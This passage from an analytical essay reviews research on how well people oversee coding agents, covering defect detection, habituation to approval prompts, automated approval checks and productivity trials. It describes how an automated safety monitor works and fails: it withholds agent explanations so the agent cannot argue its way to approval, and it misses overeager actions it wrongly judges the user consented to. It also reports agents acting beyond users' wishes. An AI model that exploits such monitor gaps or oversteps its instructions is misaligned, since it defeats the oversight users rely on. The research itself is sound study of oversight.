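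Tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Part of this gap is repair time, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have exposed the other defects. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

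After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had really worked. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but recognised the defect more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Feeling careful and catching the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check the work, such as reading code, rereading the requirements or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the fault.

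Someone who runs the supplied example five times and confidently hands in faulty code shows high perceived and behavioural oversight, but no effective oversight. A company that asks developers whether they feel in control, or counts how often they run tests, could therefore overestimate how well its review catches errors.

Participants' ratings of their thoroughness were a better sign of success than their ratings of confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough in the task where they succeeded. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough. Successful participants also spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% vs. 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye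 movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

The tasks with failing checks gave participants a reason to doubt the agent, so they offer a small test of the third premise. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a task, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One participant described treating later results as suspicious after noticing an obvious error. Doubt may therefore improve review, consistent with the premise, but wear off after a single good result. The evidence is thin, because only six people contributed to the 1-of-11 figure. Overall, participants fixed roughly 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure.

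### Approving commands one at a time

Developers can take their time reviewing finished code, but a permission prompt interrupts their other work to have them approve or reject a single action. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The company infers that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. If 3% of the requested actions were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. A developer may also reject a plan without finding a fault in it, simply because they prefer another approach. But it is plausible that developers pay more attention to plans, which describe an approach to their own goal, than to prompts, which may show only a technical command. In addition, 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking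 about shell commands.

Anthropic measured detection directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

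Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar.

The testers added little to the automated check. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that got past it, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

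Developers may be more careful with their own projects than the testers were. The testers worked in a test environment, where deleting a database would have done no real harm, and they may have cared more about finishing than about safety. Anthropic also published the results to defend its product's new default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command, safe or not, would have scored 100%.

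Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Using real sessions avoids an artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and a language model graded the harm. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

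### An automated check in place of the user

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without approval. Riskier actions, such as most shell commands, go through up to three steps:

1. A language model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
2. If the answer is to block, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.
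3. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

The quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. The full process missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though a sample that small gives only a rough estimate.

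The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that the agent couldn't talk the checker into approving something. When Anthropic tried giving this automated reviewer the explanations and the results from the agent's tools as well, it became worse at catching overeager actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the dangerous action but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could say at once whether they had. The paid testers could not, because they had no plans of their own for the code, so the experiment may underestimate how well a project's owner could catch errors. Anthropic also says that the checker should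 not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### What the prompt shows

People may also approve dangerous actions because the approval prompt leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier copying step and the user's original limit.

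Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Each person used one of four versions of the prompt, with 20 people per version.

| What the reviewer saw | Comprehension score | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 57.1% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 67.9% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
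| Those details, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 76.7% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 81.7% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The people who understood least decided fastest and approved the most unsafe requests, contrary to what one would expect from the third premise. People with better information took longer to review requests and caught more of the unsafe ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Also stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this difference could be due to chance (95% credible interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more). Stating the consequence didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps.

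Better-informed reviewers also refused slightly more safe requests. These refusals would matter more in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. Spending an extra 17 seconds per request is also easier with a dozen requests than with several hundred.

People outside software did fairly well at reviewing an agent's actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Each participant supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the unrequested actions and approved 94.1% of the actions the task required. Some may have noticed an unrequested action and allowed it anyway, since 30 of the 34 approved an unrequested call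 to the airport, perhaps because it seemed useful.

These reviewers may have done much better than Anthropic's testers because Yan described every action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The session was also short, and more than a third of the requests went beyond the task, so people had frequent reasons to be alert. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

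### Delegating beyond one's own expertise

Even a clear record doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge it. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* with 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at one technology company. Each had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees will leave, using a coding agent. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists.

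The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Agents working alone tended to do this circularly. For example, an agent might label everyone with few meetings as a leaver, then build a model that predicts who will leave from the number of meetings. The model would look extremely accurate, but only because its predictions reproduced the agent's own labeling rule.

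Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 had this fault in their work, and none of the 11 noticed. Four of them were experts by the researchers' measure, which combined experience, confidence and regular use of data-science skills.

Ma and colleagues conclude that participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid work. The evidence is stronger for the claim about completion. Participants who stayed more involved produced less complete results (a correlation of −0.59) but understood them better (0.73). The seven participants with the best understanding finished 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the others.

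Their work also scored somewhat higher for validity, with 62% of the available marks compared with 51%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scoring also makes the difference harder to interpret, because participants who never trained a model couldn't lose marks for training it badly. A longer deadline might have let the slower participants finish.

The study also provides some evidence against the third premise, though from very few participants. Five participants had little expertise and little trust in the agent. Four of them left the programming to the agent anyway, and the fifth didn't build anything. One of the four felt uncomfortable relying on the agent but saw no alternative, and said while reading its work, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". The four participants who challenged the agent's work most critically were all experts, and none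 was in the low-trust group. The only expert with low trust reviewed the work superficially.

People who had trusted agents more before the session were more confident in their results, but those results were no more complete or valid. People also misjudged their own involvement. Seven of the 12 non-experts had said they usually played a more active part than they did in the session, and none had said they usually played a less active one. Some of this gap may exist because the task was unfamiliar, unlike their usual work.

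### How practitioners check

In everyday work, people rarely review everything an agent does. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues seldom watched agents live and took shortcuts when they reviewed the work afterwards. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests, or looked over a few files and function names for anything odd. One valued test results because they were easier to review than the code.

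Each shortcut saves time but predictably misses some errors, because agents often depart from their plans and silent defects pass the available tests. A quick look can reveal an unnecessary function but is less likely to reveal a calculation that ignores refunds. Tests are a more reasonable substitute for reading the code when people write or review them carefully. One developer thought nobody would need to read an agent's code if the tests fully captured what the product should do.

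Salerno and colleagues found similar habits in interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 48% believed they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About half checked results after the agent finished, and 42% sometimes cut short or skipped reading its reasoning because of fatigue, lack of time or too much information. One interviewee said that following the reasoning closely would make them a maintainer of the AI instead of someone who benefits from it.

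Much of this behaviour is a sensible use of limited attention. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. But these figures are based on respondents' views of their own oversight, and Anthropic's testers might have described themselves just as favourably. Reviewers can also be careful about some actions but not others. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some type of action without close review.

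### Whether agents push humans out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because repeated approvals tire people and erode their skills. They also warn of a feedback loop, though they don't measure it. If a company treats users' approvals as a sign of success when it trains an agent, approvals from tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will encourage more careless approval.

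Others argue that people should check less often, at points where their judgement matters, and leave routine decisions to automatic controls. Anthropic's new default follows this approach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that approving everything defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Dissanayake and colleagues argue that users need help recognising when the evidence in front of them is too weak, rather than constant vigilance.

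Despite the title *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues agree with the other side that people should save their attention for decisions that need it and be able to review related actions together. Whether people who seldom step in can still do it well is a harder question. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors that reveal when a reviewer has stopped paying attention. They reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because search engines return results for people to evaluate, while agents take actions.

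The falling detection rate among Anthropic's testers supports the claim that approving many actions wears down attention. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often delegated to agents fixed silent defects about as well as those who rarely did. But one session can't show how anyone's ability changed over the years, and the frequent delegators may have been better programmers to begin with.

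Reducing the number of approval prompts may not help much. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, before fatigue had fully set in. In Yan's experiment, a second group used a model that automatically allowed eight routine actions and left ten for participants to review, including all seven that went beyond the task. They refused 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the group that reviewed all 18 actions.

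Yan's third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 67%, compared with 40% among people whose approval was needed for every action. Perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel that they had already taken a precaution. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because Yan recruited some of the third group separately and its members saw only the actions that their rules had left open.

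A prompt's content therefore seems to matter at least as much as how often it appears. The case for fewer checks is strongest when an automatic control handles routine commands and the user answers questions only they can answer, such as whether "clean up" includes deleting shared work. Such a prompt should also include the consequence of the action and appear before the agent does anything irreversible. Nobody has yet shown that people remain good at these rarer decisions over months of use.

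### When poor understanding leads to less review

Poor understanding can reduce review because people don't know what to check. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues usually had to trust the model when it used an unfamiliar software library. Another released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought it looked legitimate, but added, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works". A third felt reassured when two agents agreed, although both could make the same mistake.

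Time pressure has the same effect. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would tell the agent to generate it, see whether it ran and release it. "I'm not going to read anything," they said. Someone in that position may understand very little of the code and have real doubts about it, but has no time to act on them.

People tend to review more when they can see that something is missing or wrong. Another interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study stepped in when an agent claimed to have done something but didn't show the changes. Responsibility can also make people look more closely. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study read and approved every line in serious projects because coworkers would rely on the developer to know exactly how the code worked. Participants in that study gave agents much more freedom with prototypes.

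The third premise is therefore most likely to hold when a user notices a gap or failure, has enough at stake to investigate, and has the time and knowledge to do so. It is least likely to hold when the work looks finished, the checks pass and the subject is unfamiliar, because the user has no particular reason to look for silent defects and may not recognise them even after looking.

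## How review changes the net productivity gain

A 15-minute check may prevent a mistake that would take a day to repair. The review that users add therefore may not cancel the time that delegation saves, contrary to the fourth premise. The net productivity gain depends on the time spent on briefing, review and repairs, and on the faults that review misses.

### The cost of a delegated task

The expected cost of delegating a task and reviewing the result is

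expected cost = b + r + q·d·w + q·(1 − d)·L

where

- b is the time it takes to brief the agent
- r is the time it takes to review the result
- q is the chance that the result is faulty
- d is the detection rate
- w is the rework after the reviewer catches a fault
- L is the loss from a fault that the reviewer misses

Time spent and losses from faults are both measured in minutes of people's time. The reviewer catches a fault in a share q·d of tasks and misses one in q·(1 − d). If the user skips review, every fault gets through, so the total averages b + q·L per task.

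Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Briefing takes 5 minutes, review 15 and rework 40. One result in five is faulty, and the reviewer catches 60% of the faults. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. They give

cost with review = 5 + 15 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 0.4 × L = 24.8 + 0.08L

cost without review = 5 + 0.2L

| Loss from a missed fault | Delegate without review | Delegate with review | Do it by hand |
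|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 25 | 32.8 | 60 |
| 300 minutes | 65 | 48.8 | 60 |
| 1,000 minutes | 205 | 104.8 | 60 |

Delegating without review takes the least time when a missed fault loses the user less than 165 minutes. Between 165 and 440 minutes, delegating with review takes the least time, and above 440, doing the task by hand does. If a missed fault loses the user 100 minutes, a 15-minute review reduces the time saved by delegating from 35 minutes to about 27. If it loses them 300 minutes, the same review turns a loss of 5 minutes into a saving of about 11.

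Faster review widens the range of tasks worth delegating, but better detection widens it much more. Cutting review from 15 minutes to 8 raises the upper limit from 440 minutes to about 528. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% moves it to 1,640, because missed faults account for most of the total time on serious tasks. At a detection rate of 39%, the share of silent defects that participants fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, reviewed delegation would take the least total time only in the range from about 232 to 302 minutes.

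A user who overestimates their own detection rate will delegate the wrong tasks. Suppose a missed fault adds 1,000 minutes, and the user believes they catch 90% of faults when they actually catch 60%. They expect the task to take 47 minutes on average and save them 13, but it takes 105, so they lose 45. Here the user loses time because they are too confident in their own review, whereas Kukreja expects doubt to use up the productivity gain.

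The formula leaves out errors that people make when they do tasks by hand, which makes delegation look worse than it is. If 5% of the tasks done by hand had an equally serious fault that nobody caught, the upper limit would rise from 440 to about 1,173 minutes. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which makes review look better than it is. If the reviewer wrongly rejected a tenth of the correct results and wasted 20 minutes each time, review would add another 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 minutes per task.

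### METR's trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR timed 16 developers on 246 whole, real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task had an equal chance of being assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and models from the first half of 2025.

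Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. The measured time covers briefing, checking and rework, including changes developers made after a colleague reviewed their code. It does not include the colleague's time.

This result shows that people can lose time with AI without noticing. It is weaker support for the fourth premise, because the 19% is the total increase in time and doesn't show how much of it was spent on review. The researchers examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. The AI tools in the study are also out of date now.

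METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) why they consider the results unreliable.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
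| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, but their confidence intervals include zero. Selection bias is a larger problem. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

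A trial can miss a gain from AI if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts three of them to two hours but doesn't help with the rest. AI then reduces the total from 100 hours to 76, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will find no gain. For this reason, METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates (METR, 2026). It also had trouble measuring time because some developers did unrelated work while waiting for an agent.

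The developers' refusals show that people who had to check and repair the agent's work still expected a large net gain in productivity, though the first trial is a reason to doubt such expectations.

METR has since tried other methods, including an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026 (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same successful work without AI, and METR divided this estimate by the time its staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

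This method may miss much of the time spent on review. METR counted only ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message, so half an hour of reading without typing could go uncounted. METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit partly because the language model usually gave longer estimates than people did, and because staff used the agent for some tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A person who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the other half is only 2.5 times as productive overall.

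In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers estimated the effect of AI on their own work between February and April 2026. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR suggests that people spend some time on tasks that AI makes quick but that don't matter much. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

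The most recent experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids selection by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure how much time either model saves over working by hand. The task also suits delegation unusually well, because anyone can check the result by timing the script.

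METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much richer evidence from inside Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

### A company that doubled its output

Studies that time individual tasks can't measure the effect on a company's reviewers when everyone produces more code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

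Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month before the target and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The effect on the whole company could be larger, because this comparison leaves out anything that helped all developers at the same time, such as automated reviewers. The size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

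The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company responded mainly by automating review.

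| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew, to about 3.1 times its earlier level. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number with no human review rose to about 9 times its earlier level (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but most of the additional code reached the product with either an approval without comments or no human review.

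Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The 20% includes time in the queue, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend that much longer on each one. The AI-written changes may also have been harder in ways size doesn't show.

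Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. But these measures would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet or code that becomes harder to maintain. He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

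Review didn't cancel the productivity gain at this company, partly because people reviewed a smaller share of its code. To keep human review at 89%, they would have had to review about 31% more pull requests than they did. The change was probably sensible if the automated reviewers catch faults about as well as busy colleagues do, but the study didn't measure either detection rate.

The formula above does not include the cost of the agents. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At 44.3 pull requests a month, the April figure is roughly $19 per pull request, or about 12 minutes of work by someone who costs $100 an hour.

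The gain was larger in newer projects. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The developers in METR's first trial also worked on large, mature projects, which may partly explain why they lost time.

### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to trace the effect of AI from the first lines of code to finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed.

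The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. A commit is a saved set of code changes, and a release is a version of the software published for others to use.

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times (180% more) |
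| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (50% more) |
| Releases | 1.3 times (30% more) |

The researchers explain this decline with a weak-link model, in which code is of little use without the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-assisted output and human effort. It measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. A value of zero would mean code and human effort are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

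A simplified version with two equally important inputs shows what 0.25 implies:

output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

In this model, code and human effort both start at 1, which gives an output of 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to no more than 1.26, so beyond that point a company gains almost nothing from a faster coding agent unless people also do the remaining work faster.

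That remaining work includes review, deciding what to build, combining changes and preparing a launch. The fall from 180% to 30% therefore doesn't measure how much review alone reduces the gain. Releases may also have become larger, since these figures imply about 2.2 times as many commits per release. If each release contained more useful features, counting releases would understate the benefit.

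However, people's use of new software shows little sign of that benefit. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown in all four since mid-2025, though only slightly in one, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, is more optimistic about how much extra code raises output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI hasn't sped up anything else, a standard economic model predicts that their output is multiplied by 8^0.5 = 2.83. Kwa then allows for AI speeding up important code less than routine code, and arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

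This is one person's model, and others at METR disagree with it. It assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Kwa acknowledges that AI-written code may be wordier. If it takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the estimate falls to around 2. The model also has no separate term for review, so its result would be too high if researchers merged code they later had to repair.

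### Fewer approval prompts and 25% more pull requests

If review was limiting output, removing some of it should increase output. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, developers who use Claude Code's automated approval mode ship about 25% more pull requests.

The comparison doesn't show that removing prompts caused the increase. Users chose the setting themselves, and people who already delegate a lot have more reason to choose it. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison or whether it adjusted for users' earlier output. For prompts alone to account for the difference, they would need to have taken up about a fifth of the time spent on each pull request. This is conceivable, since an agent waiting for approval does nothing while its user is away.

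Automating approval of an agent's actions still leaves the finished work to be reviewed. Anthropic describes how agents at the company Nuro run overnight and return pull requests for review in the morning. Developers who ship 25% more pull requests give their colleagues 25% more to read, unless the company also automates review.

The formula suggests that manually reviewing permission prompts is often a poor use of time. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 shows a dangerous command, reading each prompt takes five seconds, and users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. Users then spend about ten hours reading prompts for every dangerous command they stop. This would be worthwhile if the command would have deleted a company's only copy of its customer data, but not if it would have deleted a test file. An automated check that catches more of these commands saves time and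 prevents more harm.

### Costs to colleagues and costs that come later

A developer's estimate of time saved by a coding agent can leave out time that other people lose. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, asked employees how many hours their own coding agent had saved or cost them. That figure excludes time they spent on AI-generated material from colleagues. If an agent saves its user 27 minutes on a task but a colleague needs an extra 30 to review the result, the user will report a gain even though the company lost time overall.

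In the same survey, 18% of respondents mentioned the burden of verifying the agent's output. One wrote that at some point "time spent on prompting and reviewing exceeds the time savings". But respondents who mentioned a burden like this rated their overall productivity no lower than others did. This fits Wu and colleagues' survey, in which most developers said agents had reduced their workload even though many found reviewing code very demanding. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, likewise found that engineers felt more productive while their attention shifted from writing code to verifying it, although the study's data end in April 2025.

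Some of the work around review predates agents and remains when an agent writes the code. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) uses the term "verification tax" for the burden of checking AI-generated changes, including reviewers' time, automated tests, rework and faults that get through. It cites a Google figure that a change's author spends, on average, about 60 minutes actively working on it between sending it for review and submitting it. If writing the change takes another hour, an agent that writes it instantly can at most halve the author's time, unless it also helps answer the reviewers' comments.

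A user who saves time now can also lose time later. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who had used an agent understood their code less well, but extended it about as well as the other students because their code was better to begin with. After adjusting for that advantage, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent users did worse. The formula omits this later loss, which occurs even if the reviewer correctly accepts the code. Careful review may reduce it by teaching the user how the code works. The loss doesn't matter for a throwaway script, but it can matter for an important program that a team maintains for years.

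### Outside programming

There is much less evidence on other kinds of work. Neither the HANSEL experiment nor Dizon and colleagues' website experiment can show whether review cancels a productivity gain. The HANSEL experiment timed people as they checked a web agent's answers, but nobody in it worked without an agent. Dizon and colleagues included people who worked without an agent, but didn't time checking separately.

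We have better evidence about how often agents' work is unusable. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work and judge whether a paying client would accept it. The best agent tested, Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared.

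Review isn't the main problem when so much of the work is unacceptable. Suppose a user catches every bad result and has to redo it by hand. For a 60-minute task, delegation then saves time only if

briefing + review < 60 × (1 − q)

If one result in five is bad, briefing and review can take up to 48 minutes before delegating stops saving time, but the limit falls to about 9.5 minutes if 84.2% are bad, as on these projects. Most of the user's time then goes to redoing work, so even a user who trusted the agent completely would gain little.

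This calculation is too pessimistic for everyday use, because people don't choose tasks at random and a result that a client would reject may still be a useful draft. But newer models haven't removed the problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

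### When review cancels the gain and when it only reduces it

Rearranging the cost formula gives the longest review that still leaves a gain over working by hand:

longest review = time by hand − b − q·d·w − q·(1 − d)·L

In the first example, the user breaks even with a 42-minute review if a missed fault wastes 100 minutes, and with a 26-minute review if it wastes 300. If a missed fault wastes more than about 628 minutes, even an instant review would leave a net loss, because a reviewer who catches only 60% of faults lets too many through. The user would then need a better way to find faults or a way to limit the damage, such as a backup.

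More review cancels the productivity gain if it takes time without catching more faults. Suppose a missed fault adds 300 minutes and a doubtful user reviews for 30 minutes instead of 15. If the detection rate stays at 60%, the task takes 63.8 minutes on average, which is longer than doing it by hand. If the extra review raises the detection rate to 90%, the task takes 48.2 minutes, slightly less than with the shorter review. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, running the supplied example again would have taken time without catching more faults, while testing whether a refund cancels a charge would have caught more.

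The time saved also depends on the length of the task. If a ten-minute task needs two minutes of briefing, five of review and seven of rework when review finds a fault, and the rates of faults and detection are the same as before, delegation saves about two minutes on average before counting missed faults. It saves nothing if a missed fault loses the user 27 minutes or more. If a four-hour task needs 15 minutes of briefing, an hour of review and 80 minutes of rework when review finds a fault, and a missed fault loses the user 300 minutes, delegation takes about 109 minutes on average and saves more than two hours.

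The number of reviewers may limit a team's productivity gain. If they can handle 100 pull requests a week and agents raise the number submitted from 90 to 150, the team can merge only 11% more, however much time each author saves. The rest wait until the company finds more reviewers, automates some of the review or lowers its standards. The company that doubled its output avoided this limit mostly through automation and quick approvals.

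In the GitHub data, output still rose by 30% at the release stage, so the human work after coding reduced the gain without cancelling it. METR's first trial found a net loss, but it used early-2025 tools and did not isolate the effect of review. To test the fourth premise directly, researchers would have to randomly assign comparable tasks to be done by hand, with an agent and light review, or with an agent and thorough review. They would also need to count colleagues' time as well as the user's, and follow the finished work long enough to find faults that reviewers missed.
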